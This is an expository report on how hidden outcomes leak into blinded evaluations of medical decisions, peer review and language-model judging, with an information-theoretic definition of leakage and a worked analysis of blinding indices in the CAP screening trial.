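# Outcome leakage in blinded evaluation of decisions and reasoning

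## What blinded evaluation hides and how the result gets out

Outcome-blind evaluation means judging a decision, a study or an argument without knowing how it turned out. Some journals send reviewers a manuscript without its results. Medical researchers ask a doctor to assess a colleague's care from a case file that leaves out what happened to the patient, and AI researchers score a model's reasoning with the final answer removed. The outcome (what happened after the decision, or what the study found) stays hidden so that the evaluator rates quality rather than luck. It is hard to hide because the material the evaluator reads may contain cues, which are details that point to the outcome. Outcome leakage occurs when this material gives the evaluator information about the outcome that the decision-maker did not have at the time.

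### One decision, two marks

A trainee in general practice sees a patient who is short of breath. The trainee assumes pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics, without considering or testing for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. In one version, the antibiotics work and the patient recovers. In the other, the patient has a clot and deteriorates. The trainee's reasoning, including the failure to consider a clot, is the same in both versions.

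van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, put six ambiguous cases of this kind to 62 doctors who supervise trainees for Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. Each case had two versions, which differed only in a final sentence on how the patient fared. Every supervisor read three cases with good endings and three with bad ones, in randomly assigned combinations, and gave each trainee a mark from 1 to 10. The same work earned 6.26 on average when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so the ending alone moved the average from a pass to a fail.

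The supervisors' written comments would not have revealed this. About 97% of their remarks concerned the diagnostic process, whichever ending they had read, but they made more critical points about that process when the ending was bad (2.35 per case) than when it was good (1.80). A trainee would see sensible remarks about reasoning and could not tell which of them the patient's bad luck had prompted. Reflection did not help either, as the gap in marks was the same when the supervisors marked again after writing their comments.

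Outcome bias is rating the same decision higher or lower because of how it turned out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) noted that an evaluator who does not know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad outcome as a hint that the decision-maker had grounds to expect it. To isolate the bias, the evaluator needs all the relevant information the decision-maker had, so that the outcome adds none. Baron and Hershey therefore stated the odds. In one of their cases, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients, and the operation then succeeds or fails.

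Their first experiment had only 20 participants, all students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw a single ending. On a scale from −3 to 3, the physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Even participants who said that evaluators should disregard outcomes showed the bias, so holding that belief gives little protection. Van Sassen and colleagues cite earlier work in which cautioning reviewers did not work either, which leaves hiding the ending as the remaining option.

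Hiding the outcome can keep it from changing how evaluators judge a decision. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) gave 191 Dutch physicians four emergency cases with a good ending, a bad ending or none. For a patient with abdominal pain, 88% of those who read a good ending called the care adequate, as did 84% of those who read no ending and 44% of those who read a bad one. The bad ending had the larger effect in that case. For a patient with chest pain, whose care the researchers had chosen as an example of poor quality, the figures were 24%, 8% and 5%, so the good ending had the larger effect. In a headache case with excellent care, the ending made no measurable difference. A leaked outcome can therefore make a decision look better or worse, and sometimes it may have no effect.

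Van Sassen and colleagues advise against hiding the outcome in everyday supervision, because bad outcomes draw out detailed criticism that trainees can learn from. They suggest separating the mark from the comments. This is a sensible compromise for teaching, and it doesn't weaken the case for hiding the outcome when giving the mark.

### Where evaluators work blind

In science the usual form is results-free review, in which reviewers receive a manuscript without its results and discussion. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) supports it with an experiment that Michael Mahoney published in 1977. Mahoney gave referees manuscripts with identical introductions and methods but different findings, and the referees rated the methods nearly twice as high when the results were positive. *Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Results-Blind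 Peer Review* (Button, Clark and colleagues) describes a two-stage version that the journal *BMC Psychology* later tried. Reviewers first judge the rationale and methods alone. They then see the full paper, and the editors can withdraw an acceptance only if the results and discussion depart unjustifiably from the stated aims and methods. Authors of 14 of the first 50 submissions took part. In a Registered Report, reviewers assess the protocol before data collection begins, and the journal commits to publishing whatever the study finds, as *Reforming research funding* (2025) explains.

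Case-record review applies the same idea to medical care. In *Adherence to guidelines and suboptimal practice in term breech delivery*, researchers in Norway compared breech births that ended in the baby's death with control deliveries. Two consultant obstetricians from other hospitals received a detailed summary of each pregnancy and delivery, with copies of the fetal heart monitoring. The summaries omitted the newborn's condition, and the obstetricians did not know which deliveries were controls. They had to record departures from the national guidelines and judge whether the management had been suboptimal.

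The newest setting involves language models, programs that generate text after being trained on large amounts of it to predict what comes next. Many of them write a reasoning trace, a step-by-step text that precedes the final answer. A language model used as a judge of other work, called a language-model judge, takes an instruction, a question and one or more candidate responses. It returns a score or, in the pairwise form that *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes, a preference between two responses. The outcome here is the final answer and whether it is right. It makes sense to hide it from someone grading the reasoning because, as *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) points out, a correct answer can follow from flawed reasoning.

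*Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how sensitive models are to the wording of a prompt, shows how weak this blinding can be. Its judge rates the quality of a trace's reasoning from 0 to 100, with the "final answer stripped to avoid bias", but the same prompt contains the correct answer to the question. If the remaining steps make clear where the trace was heading, the judge can still tell whether its answer was right. Traces often do make this clear, and the method of *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) depends on it. In that study, a judge model reads a trace without the question or the correct answer and reports the letter of the multiple-choice option that the trace reached. The same text could reveal the conclusion to a judge who is not supposed to know it.

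### Five routes of escape

Deleting the sentence that states the result closes the obvious route. At least five others stay open.

The person who wrote the text often knew the result. A researcher who knows that a baby died may write two sentences about a doubtful heart tracing that would otherwise have got one. That emphasis can slant a summary even if every sentence in it is true. In the Norwegian study, the first author wrote the summaries for the outside examiners, and the design cannot rule out that knowledge of the deaths influenced how the summaries were written.

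The actions in a record may be reactions to the result. A reviewer who reads that someone called the surgeon back at two in the morning can infer a good deal about how the operation went, even if the result has been removed. Cutting the record off at a fixed time removes later reactions but leaves any that came before the cut-off. *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care*, a plan for comparing weekend with weekday hospital admissions, stops the assessment seven days after admission. The limit is there to focus on early care, but it also removes reactions recorded after the seventh day.

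The way cases are selected can reveal their outcome before anyone reads them. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* describes a British exercise in which 22 clinicians reviewed the case notes of 191 patients, all of whom had died. Redaction, the deletion or rewriting of passages that reveal the outcome, is useless here because anyone who knows why the cases were chosen already knows the outcome. The problem is common because bad outcomes are what prompt reviews. Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. The natural fix is to mix in cases with good outcomes, as the Norwegian researchers did.

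Evaluators can also look the result up, or remember it. When *Comparative Political Studies* tried results-free review for a special issue, its guest editors, Findley, Jensen and colleagues (2016), in *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?*, asked authors of finished studies for credible documentation that the results were not in circulation where a reviewer could find them. Sometimes the look-up takes no searching at all. The weekend-admission protocol keeps reviewers from being told the day of the week but leaves the dates in the records, because the reviewers need them to judge the timing of care. A calendar does the rest. (The hidden fact there was the day of admission and not the outcome, but a date can lead to an outcome in the same way.)

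A language model acting as judge may have seen the answer in its training data, or may work it out. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which pools several judges' criticisms of a trace, instructs the model that merges them not to solve the problem. Whatever its original purpose, such a rule also helps with blinding if the model follows it. The answer can also leak through the files supplied with a task. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) used a language model to review research reports and, for one pass, tried to keep the reports' conclusions out of the prompt, but the supplied files stated them. This pass produced six substantive findings that six ordinary passes had missed, but they cannot be attributed to blinding because the model had access to the conclusions.

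Finally, the result may be easy to guess without any cue. Button and colleagues cite a 2010 analysis in which over 92% of papers in psychology and psychiatry claimed support for the hypothesis they tested. A reviewer who assumed that every such paper claimed support would be right more than nine times in ten without reading them. The figure comes from published papers, and the rate among submissions may be lower. Still, a guess test, which asks blinded evaluators to name the hidden result, means little unless the analysis accounts for correct guesses made this way.

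### What sound blinding requires

Clinical trials have long faced a similar problem, although there the hidden fact is usually the treatment, and the assessor has to determine the patient's outcome. Kahan, Cro and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible*, argue that blinding the assessor is not sufficient. In their hypothetical example, a committee decides whether a patient suffered an adverse event without knowing which treatment the patient received, but it relies on a description by a researcher who does know. If that researcher exaggerates or downplays the event, the committee's decision will reflect the distortion.

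So Kahan and colleagues set two conditions:

1. The assessor does not know which treatment the patient received.
2. Knowledge of the treatment cannot have influenced the information on which the assessor relies.

Blinding evaluators to outcomes has the same two requirements as blinding them to treatments. The evaluator must not know how the case ended, and nobody who knew may have shaped the material. Outcomes are easier to handle in one respect, because knowledge of an outcome cannot influence a note written before the outcome occurred, whereas a doctor who knows the treatment from the start can let it influence every later note. Much therefore depends on when people wrote the material and whether anyone edited it afterwards.

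Kahan and colleagues took the requirement of untainted material seriously in TRIGGER, their trial of blood-transfusion policies for patients with bleeding in the upper gut. Everyone on a hospital's staff knew its policy. The researchers considered a blinded committee but rejected it, partly because an unblinded clinician might have had to prepare the committee's notes. Instead, they narrowed the definition of further bleeding to active bleeding that doctors had confirmed by endoscopy, surgery or radiology, and dropped the judgments about symptoms. This works well for questions such as whether a patient is bleeding. It is less useful for assessing whether a decision was good, because that assessment depends on judgment.

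Most blinding procedures withhold information from the evaluator but not from the people who produce the material being evaluated. A recent comparison of heart-failure drugs, *Mechanisms and clinical outcomes of sacubitril-valsartan and SGLT2 inhibitors in heart failure*, removed medication details from the records before assessors saw them, but the clinicians treating the patients had known which drug each was taking. The Norwegian examiners did not know which babies had died, but they read summaries by someone who could have known. Results-free review of a finished study has the same gap, since researchers who already have their findings can choose which hypotheses to stress and which methods to defend at length.

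Registered Reports prevent outcome leakage because reviewers assess the study before it has a result. For the three articles that Findley and colleagues accepted for their special issue, neither the authors nor the reviewers knew the results at the time of review either. Two research teams collected their data only after peer review, and the third used data that already existed. According to Button and colleagues, reviewing a protocol first can delay the start of a study by several months. The format also requires a planned study, so it cannot be used for an emergency admission. The nearest equivalent in a case file is raw material such as the fetal heart tracings, which a monitor recorded during labour and no later author could reword.

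## Theory: telling leakage from legitimate prediction

An obstetrician who reviews an alarming fetal heart tracing will expect a bad outcome and will often be right. This prediction is legitimate because the doctors on duty could see the tracing too. If the obstetrician instead guesses the outcome from the length of a summary whose writer knew the result, the guess relies on information nobody had during labour. Blinding should prevent the second kind of guess but not the first. We need a general definition to tell the two apart in other cases.

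### Foresight and leakage

Let D be everything the decision-maker did, knew or could have looked up by the time of the decision, Y the outcome, and T the text the evaluator reads. Foresight is what D reveals about Y, or I(Y;D), where I is mutual information. Leakage is what T reveals about Y to someone who already has D, or I(Y;T|D), where the bar means "given". The mathematics is standard, but its application to blinded evaluation is original to this report, and the cases that illustrate it are invented.

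The mutual information between two things is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a certain result has none. The uncertainty is calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible result by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adding up the products and reversing the sign. An outcome that is bad in 20% of cases has 0.72 bits of uncertainty. *Information measures*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, shows that mutual information is never negative and is zero only when the two things are independent.

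Suppose a risk score, known on admission, splits patients into equal halves. Among low-risk patients 5% do badly, and among high-risk patients 35% do, which averages out at 20%. Someone who knows the score still faces 0.29 bits of uncertainty about a low-risk patient and 0.93 about a high-risk one, or 0.61 on average. If the score is all that D reveals about the outcome, foresight is 0.72 − 0.61 = 0.11 bits. Now add a stray sentence that gives away the ending. The remaining 0.61 bits disappear, and all of them count as leakage. The two parts always add up in this way, by what the lecture notes call the small chain rule:

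I(Y;D,T) = I(Y;D) + I(Y;T|D)

Because the measure is an average, a rare giveaway barely affects it. If one file in a hundred mentions a post-mortem, all of those files are bad cases, and D carries no information about the outcome, then leakage is only about 0.02 bits out of 0.72. That is tolerable in a study of average marks across a hospital, but the blinding has failed completely for a doctor whose file mentions the post-mortem.

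### When leakage is zero

Suppose the writer produces T from D alone, before anyone knows Y. The writer may paraphrase, shorten or even choose sentences by rolling dice, as long as nothing else connected with the outcome affects the result. For any given D, the text is then equally likely to come out as it did whether the patient goes on to live or die:

P(T|D,Y) = P(T|D)

Someone who already has D therefore learns nothing about Y from T, and leakage is zero. Information theorists draw this as a chain, Y → D → T. The arrows mean that T is connected with Y only through D; they do not give the order of events. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, conditional mutual information is zero exactly when such a chain holds, so any departure from it is leakage. The chain also means that a text someone produces from D alone cannot predict the outcome better than D does.

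*Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) gives a similar condition for simulations of past trading decisions. If two runs have the same past and differ only in what happens later, the simulated decision must be the same in both. For a case summary, the equivalent question is whether the writer would have produced the same text if the patient had recovered.

Text that predates the outcome can still leak it if something informative happens between the decision and the outcome. A rule based only on dates is therefore not always enough, though it is how Registered Reports get their protection. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, compare leaks in the data that train a prediction model to inadvertent unblinding in a trial. In one of their examples, the record of a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening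 reaction to infection, can show fever and a racing heart before anyone formally labels the condition but when it is already obvious. A nurse's note written two hours after a decision can leak in the same way, even though nobody yet knows how the case will end. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) likewise warns that the common advice to apply a "no time machine rule" is not enough to avoid leakage.

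A text can also leak when every sentence in it comes from D, as when a summariser mentions a doubtful tracing only if the baby died. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines the problem for programs that select the inputs that matter to a prediction. A selector is free of label leakage if knowing what it selected does not change the probabilities of the label, the thing to be predicted. Redaction also fails this test if a redactor who knows the outcomes cuts more from the bad cases, because the gaps then hint at the outcome.

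For early prediction from the logs of online learning systems, *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026) requires researchers to discard records from after the prediction time before they aggregate or transform anything. If they filter afterwards, the totals may still include later information. Similarly, if someone summarises a whole case file and then removes anything that happened after the decision, the rest of the summary may still reflect those later events.

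Finally, a cue that is uninformative by itself can reveal the outcome when combined with D. Suppose the hidden outcome is the final diagnosis, two diagnoses are equally common, and doctors revise half of their initial diagnoses. A letter that mentions an "unchanged diagnosis" leaves the odds at fifty-fifty, but anyone who also has the admission note, which gives the initial diagnosis, knows the final one. A redactor who checks the letter separately would see no reason to redact it.

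### Leakage in prediction research

Researchers who build prediction models have worried about leakage for much longer than people who run blinded reviews. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) found reports of it in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. Leakage makes a prediction model look more skilful than it is, whereas in a blinded review it distorts the reviewer's judgment of someone else. The definitions used in prediction modelling still apply fairly well to blinded review.

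*Leakage in data mining* (2012) describes leakage as the introduction of information about the target that should not be "legitimately available". This definition depends almost entirely on what "legitimately" means. In blinded evaluation, D determines the meaning, and information is legitimate if the decision-maker had it or could have had it. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards, describes leakage as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. This broader definition also covers errors with no counterpart in a case review, such as rescaling the training and test data together.

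Strong prediction alone does not show that anything has leaked. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) distinguishes "powerful" features, which correlate highly with the target, from leaking features, which are illegitimate in themselves. In predicting a patient's death, a high risk score on admission is a powerful feature, while a mention of the post-mortem is a leaking one.

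The closest published formula to I(Y;T|D) comes from research on automated fact-checking. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) define leakage as I(R;K|E), where E is the selected evidence from before the claim, K is a numerical summary of the outcome, and R is the representation that a language model and a small trained network form of the claim and its evidence. The two formulas have the same form, but R is internal to the judge, so it can contain an outcome that the model memorised in training and that inspecting the text would not reveal.

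Another approach compares how much information two sources carry in total about the outcome. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) examines models that make predictions through human-named concepts. It identifies "task leakage" when the model's version of a concept carries more information about the label than the concept itself does. In blinded evaluation, the equivalent would be a text that predicts the outcome better than D. Such a text must leak, because a text based only on D can't predict the outcome better than D does. But this comparison can't rule out a leak. A summary that omits the risk score but includes a hint about how the case ended may predict the outcome no better than D, even though it leaks.

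### How weak cues add up

Few texts state the outcome outright. More often they contain several hints, each too weak to worry about alone. Suppose an expert who has all of D puts the chance of a bad outcome at 20%. The file also shows two later details, a second page to the note and a senior doctor's countersignature.

Long notes occur in 60% of bad cases and 20% of good ones, so they are three times as common when the outcome is bad, a likelihood ratio of 3. Countersignatures occur in 40% of bad cases and 10% of good ones, a ratio of 4. Among 1,000 such cases, 200 end badly and 800 end well. A long note appears in 120 of the bad cases and 160 of the good ones, so seeing one raises the chance of a bad outcome from 20% to 43%. A countersignature, considered on its own, raises it to 50%. If the cues are independent within the bad cases and within the good ones, both appear in 48 bad cases and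 16 good ones, and the chance is 48 in 64, or 75%.

The calculation is quicker with odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by 3 and by 4 gives 12 to 4, which is 75% again. A redactor who checked each cue separately, and removed it only if it made a bad outcome more likely than not, would have left both in. Missing cues are also informative, since a short note without a countersignature lowers the chance of a bad outcome from 20% to about 8%.

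Real cues are seldom independent. If the senior doctor countersigns only long notes, the length of a countersigned note adds no information, and the chance with both cues present is 50%. Correlation can also raise the chance. If the two cues coincide in only 8 good cases instead of 16, and still in 48 bad ones, the chance is 86%. The correct rule is to multiply the ratio for the long note by the ratio for the countersignature *among long notes*. In the first example, an evaluator who multiplies 3 by 4 instead will feel 75% sure when the evidence supports 50%. Outcome bias presumably depends on what the evaluator believes, so overlapping cues may do more harm than the information they carry would suggest.

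Selection changes the chance of a bad outcome before the evaluator opens the file. If a hospital refers 90% of its bad cases for review and 10% of its good ones, referral is a cue with a ratio of 9. It raises the chance from 20% to 69%, and the two independent cues then raise it to 96%. If the hospital refers only bad cases, the chance is 100% whatever the file contains. A researcher who calculated leakage within that pool would get zero, because an outcome that never varies leaves no uncertainty to remove. The calculation has to cover every case the hospital might have referred and count the referral as part of T.

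Adding good cases until they make up half the pool lowers the starting probability to 50%. The long note and the countersignature still raise it to 92%, so balancing the pool doesn't remove the need to deal with the other cues.

### What redaction has to leave in

Deleting everything that helps a reader predict the outcome would defeat the purpose of the review, because no reader could then tell sound decisions from poor ones. Suppose half of all decisions are sound and lead to harm in 10% of cases, and the other half are poor and lead to harm in 30%. An evaluator who can tell whether a decision is sound or poor gains about 0.05 bits of information about its outcome. Any text that lets the evaluator recognise quality must therefore predict the outcome at least that well.

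The argument assumes only that better decisions lead to better outcomes on average, and it limits what any redaction can achieve. Redaction should aim for I(Y;T|D) = 0, where the text gives no information about the outcome beyond what D already gives. Aiming for I(Y;T) = 0, where the text gives no information about the outcome at all, removes the evidence of quality along with the leak.

An experiment by Lu and Setiawan shows how hard it can be to remove a leak without also removing legitimate information. They asked a language model to judge 2,554 claims as true or false with no evidence, then again after masking names of people, places and the like. The share of true claims that the model recognised fell from 42% to 13%. Lu and Setiawan conclude that the names had helped the model recall how events turned out. In support, they report that results moved the other way in a control model whose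 training ended before the events. But one masked claim read, in effect, that some country had developed a new vaccine against something, which is too vague to check even by legitimate means. Part of the fall may therefore have occurred because masking removed information needed to judge the claims.

Experts rely on context too. Lasko and colleagues point out that a radiologist wants to know who ordered a film and why, as well as what it shows. They also expect a clinical model to perform worse when any non-redundant information is removed from it. A redactor who removes names, times and reasons for referral will prevent some leakage of the outcome but also make the evaluators worse at their job.

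Some passages contain both evidence of quality and a cue, so someone has to decide how much evidence to give up to reduce leakage. Lu and Setiawan make this trade-off explicit in their network's training objective, which rewards information about whether the claim is true and subtracts the leakage multiplied by a weight, λ. A redactor applies a similar weight with every deletion, usually without stating it.

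### Hidden outcomes and hidden treatments

Drug trials hide a randomly assigned treatment. Kahan and colleagues write that the main goal of a randomised trial is to ensure that the groups have no systematic differences apart from the intervention. Random allocation is independent of everything about the patient beforehand, including age, symptoms and the referring doctor's opinion. The allocation therefore has zero mutual information with those baseline facts and with any text written from them alone.

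If assessors in a randomized trial see only baseline material and correctly name the treatment more often than chance would predict, over enough patients to rule out luck, then information about the allocation has reached them. Trials that allocate in small balanced blocks need more care, because someone who knows the earlier assignments can work out the last one in a block. The inference holds only for baseline material, because once treatment starts, side effects and recoveries can reveal the drug even if nobody has broken the rules.

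Outcomes do not have this independence. In the earlier example, sound decisions carry a 10% risk of harm and poor ones a 30% risk. Suppose evaluators receive pairs of files that contain no leaked outcome information, one from a case that ended well and one from a case that ended badly, and have to say which is which. Evaluators who recognise quality will pick the poorer decision as the one that ended badly, and guess when the two are equally good. Even without leakage, they will be right 66% of the time, against 50% for pure guessing.

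Above-chance guessing therefore does not prove that a hidden outcome leaked unless we know how well readers could have predicted it from D. Studies of how often trial assessors guess the treatment can show that people pick up cues, but they do not provide this baseline for a hidden outcome.

### Notes written after the event

A critic could object that D does not exist in the written record. Doctors write many notes hours after the decision, some after learning the result, so any line between D and T looks arbitrary.

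Fonseca answers this objection by distinguishing two times. A datum's reference time is the moment it describes, and its availability is when someone could first read it. A company's restated earnings, for instance, describe an old quarter but become available only later. Suppose a doctor writes at nine in the evening that the patient looked well at three. If the doctor saw this at three, the observation belongs to D no matter when the doctor recorded it. The sentence, with its wording and emphasis, belongs to T. D consists of facts and T of documents, so the objection does not refute the definition.

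Evaluators can learn many of those facts only from such sentences, and they cannot tell an honest memory from one improved by knowing the result. The objection succeeds as a criticism of attempts to *measure* leakage from late notes.

Timestamps are only a limited help in identifying leakage. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that learn from after-the-fact billing codes, gives the example of the "present on admission" flag in American hospital data. Staff assign the flag after they have coded the diagnosis, so it does not prove that the condition was known at admission. The paper recommends relying on the time at which the record system stored an entry. It also advises researchers to fix the moment of prediction in advance, and reviewers of decisions should do the same. For example, a call to the surgeon at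 two in the morning about a complication is leakage if reviewers are judging the decision to operate, but it is part of D if they are judging how the surgeon handled the complication.

Lu and Setiawan measured how much evidence is lost when only securely dated entries are kept. Of 5,565 pieces of evidence in one fact-checking collection, 2,232 had a reliable publication date, 2,252 had only the date on which an archive saved the page, and 1,081 had no date at all. When they admitted only evidence that could be dated to the day of the claim or earlier, 54% of the claims in their timing analysis had none left. Admitting all the evidence raised the model's accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, but they attribute only 3.1 of those points to hindsight. The strict rule had also excluded evidence that may have been legitimate.

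A late note can be a cue to the outcome just by existing, for example if staff write up an afternoon in detail only when the evening goes badly. Fonseca proves a related limit for software. When the availability of data can depend on the data's values, a search can find particular leaks, but no general procedure can certify that there are none. The theorem is about programs, which hospital records resemble only loosely. Still, a review panel can test whether the late notes matter in a given case by having one group of evaluators mark it with the notes and another mark it without them. If the marks agree, the panel does not have to decide whether the notes are leakage or legitimate evidence.

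## How to test whether blinding held

The most direct way to test whether blinding held is to ask evaluators to guess what was hidden. This guess test and the two statistics that summarise it come from clinical trials, where the hidden fact is usually the treatment. When the hidden fact is an outcome, the test needs a different benchmark, because a good evaluator can sometimes predict the outcome from legitimate evidence.

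### Asking for a guess

The question should name exactly what the redactor tried to hide. "Did this patient leave hospital alive?" is better than "Did the case go well?", which two evaluators may understand differently.

Researchers disagree about whether to offer "don't know" as an answer when asking participants which treatment they received. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, would leave it out. In their trial, which compares a heart procedure with a sham, 29% of patients at one site said they didn't know which they had received, compared with 72% at another. They conclude that the use of "don't know" depends heavily on how staff and patients interact. They argue that someone with no idea can pick at random, though they admit that some people will leave the question blank.

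A compromise is to offer "don't know" and then press those who choose it for a guess. An American trial of statins, published in 1994, did this and also asked patients how strongly they believed their answer. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, reproduce the counts. Among patients with a strong belief, 90% of those on a statin and 58% of those on placebo thought they were taking the statin. Among patients with a weaker belief, the figures were 68% and 43%. Among those who had first said they didn't know, they were 48% and 44%. These last patients really did know next to nothing, and the confidence rating helped to show who knew more. (Only 19 placebo patients held a strong belief, so the 58% is rough.)

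Evaluators should also give reasons for their guesses, because the same guess can have different causes. *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials* (Webster, Bishop and colleagues, 2021) describes two hypothetical patients who both guess that they are on the real antidepressant, one because of a dry mouth and the other because they feel better. The dry mouth is a side effect that reveals the treatment, whereas feeling better may simply mean that the drug works. However, evaluators may not be able to report everything that influenced them. The supervisors in van Sassen and colleagues' experiment wrote almost entirely about the diagnostic process, even though the outcome was changing their marks.

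The order of the questions also matters. An evaluator who has to guess the outcome before rating the decision will start reading the file for clues, and the guess may then affect the rating. If the rating comes first, it can affect the guess, because someone who has just given a decision 4 out of 10 may assume that it ended badly. It is usually safer to take the rating first and lock it, since the rating is the purpose of the review. A panel that wants to measure the effect of order can randomise it on a separate set of practice files.

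### James's index and Bang's index

The raw share of correct guesses is hard to interpret when some people decline to guess, so trial researchers mostly use two indices. Bang's index, from 2004, is the simpler one. It covers one group at a time:

Bang's index = share of correct guesses − share of wrong guesses

Both shares are fractions of the whole group, including those who answered "don't know". The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses wrongly, and 0 if correct and wrong guesses are equal in number or nobody guesses.

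James's index, from 1996, gives one figure for the whole trial. With the usual weights, the formula in Muñoz Laguna and colleagues' tutorial simplifies to:

James's index = U + (1 − U) × W / (2W₀)

Here U is the share of "don't know" answers, and W is the share of wrong answers among people who guessed. W₀ is the share of wrong answers we would expect among them if their guesses were unrelated to the truth. In a trial with arms A and B, W₀ is the share who guessed A times the share who were in B, plus the share who guessed B times the share who were in A.

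James's index is 0 if everyone guesses correctly, 0.5 if everyone guesses and the guesses are unrelated to the truth, and 1 if everyone says "don't know". It is also 1 when everyone in two equal-sized groups guesses wrongly, even though that pattern means something distinguished the groups. Petroff and colleagues point out that 0.5 is ambiguous too, because it can mean either that everyone guessed at random or that half the people knew the answer and the other half said they didn't know.

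Researchers often treat blinding as successful if James's index is above 0.5, or if Bang's is within 0.2 or 0.3 of zero. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues call these cut-offs ad hoc and prefer the estimate with its margin of error. In one of their examples, cardiologists guessed whether AI or a sonographer had made the initial interpretation they were reviewing. Bang's index was 0.07 for the AI's interpretations and 0.09 for the sonographers'. With about 3,500 answers, both values were clearly above zero, so the cardiologists could tell the two apart slightly better than chance, but either cut-off for Bang's index would count the blinding as successful.

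Bang's index can also suggest that blinding failed when it didn't. In a Chinese acupuncture trial, all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed correctly, which gives an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 patients in the sham group also thought they had real acupuncture, which gives an index of −0.81, so nearly everyone believed the same thing whatever their treatment. The two values add up to 0.19, much closer to the zero we would expect if beliefs did not depend on treatment.

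### The CAP trial

CAP is a British trial of prostate cancer screening with the PSA test, a blood test for a protein made by the prostate. Its researchers randomly assigned more than 550 general practices, with over 415,000 men aged 50 to 69, either to offer a single PSA test or to follow the usual National Health Service programme. The main outcome is death from prostate cancer, so someone has to decide what each man died of. A doctor who knows a man was in the screening group might more readily attribute his death to the cancer.

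Trained researchers wrote a short summary of each man's medical records, meant to hide which trial arm he had been in, and up to four outside doctors independently judged the cause of death. The same questionnaire asked the doctors which arm they thought the man had been in, with "unsure" as an option, and why. In *Standardisation of information submitted to an endpoint committee for cause of death*, Williams, Hill and colleagues (2015) compared 510 of these assessments from a first phase with 589 from a second, after they had tightened the rules for writing summaries. The doctors were blinded to the trial arm rather than to an outcome, since they knew that every man had died.

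The rules in the first phase already banned the word "screening", the name of the linked treatment trial and phrases typical of it, such as "research nurse". They also banned any mention of who had referred the man. Reviewers still found cues. They pointed to missing PSA tests, to symptoms at diagnosis, and to the timing of tests and treatment. In January 2011 the researchers banned descriptions of how the man first presented, and in June 2011 they removed or blurred four more cues:

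- Age at diagnosis disappeared from the closing overview. Men whose cancer the trial's test had found were 50 to 69, while control patients could be older.
- Summaries gave only the PSA result at diagnosis and the last three readings or other significant ones. A long run of regular tests suggested that the man was in the "active monitoring" group of the treatment trial, which recruited from the screening arm.
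- "PSA at diagnosis" now meant the reading closest to the diagnosis. The first reading could have come from the trial's own testing clinic.
- Dates of early investigations and treatments gave the month and year but not the day, because screened men often went through the same sequence of appointments.

The table gives the reviewers' guesses before and after these changes, with Bang's index worked out from the percentages.

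| Phase and true arm | Correct | Wrong | Unsure | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, screening | 21% | 46% | 33% | −0.25 |
| Phase 1, control | 68% | 2% | 30% | +0.66 |
| Phase 2, screening | 9% | 46% | 45% | −0.37 |
| Phase 2, control | 46% | 6% | 48% | +0.40 |

Blinding improved a great deal in the second phase, when reviewers' guesses became almost unrelated to the actual arm. These index values alone don't show the improvement. The index for the screening arm moved further from zero, and both arms still fall outside either cut-off. The improvement is visible when we compare how often reviewers made each guess in the two arms. In phase 1, they guessed "screening" for 21% of the screening cases and only 2% of the control cases. In phase 2, they did so for 9% and 6%. They guessed "control" for 46% of screening cases and 68% of control cases in phase 1, and for 46% of both in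 phase 2.

The remaining pattern was a habit of guessing "control". This habit makes reviewers right about control cases and wrong about screening cases, so it raises Bang's index in the control arm and lowers it in the screening arm by about the same amount. Adding the two values cancels this effect, and their sum fell from 0.41 to 0.03.

The habit made sense because about 59% of the men in the screening arm either did not respond to the invitation or never received one, and their records looked much like those of control patients. In phase 2, advanced disease or a high PSA result led reviewers to guess "control" in 23% of control assessments and 21% of screening assessments, so this cue, though still in the text, no longer distinguished the arms.

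Calculating James's index requires the number of assessments in each arm, which Williams and colleagues could not disclose while the trial was running. If the arms were equal in size, the index rose from 0.56 to 0.72. Both figures are above 0.5, so a researcher who relied on that cut-off would have accepted the phase 1 summaries without revising them.

With about 300 assessments per arm, chance alone could easily produce the remaining gap between 9% and 6%, but a real gap of six or seven points could also have produced it. The two phases covered different deaths, so a change in the mix of cases may explain part of the improvement. Reviewers rated the summaries 8.7 out of 10 for quality in both phases, which suggests that the stricter rules did no obvious harm, although reviewers cannot easily judge the importance of a fact they were never shown.

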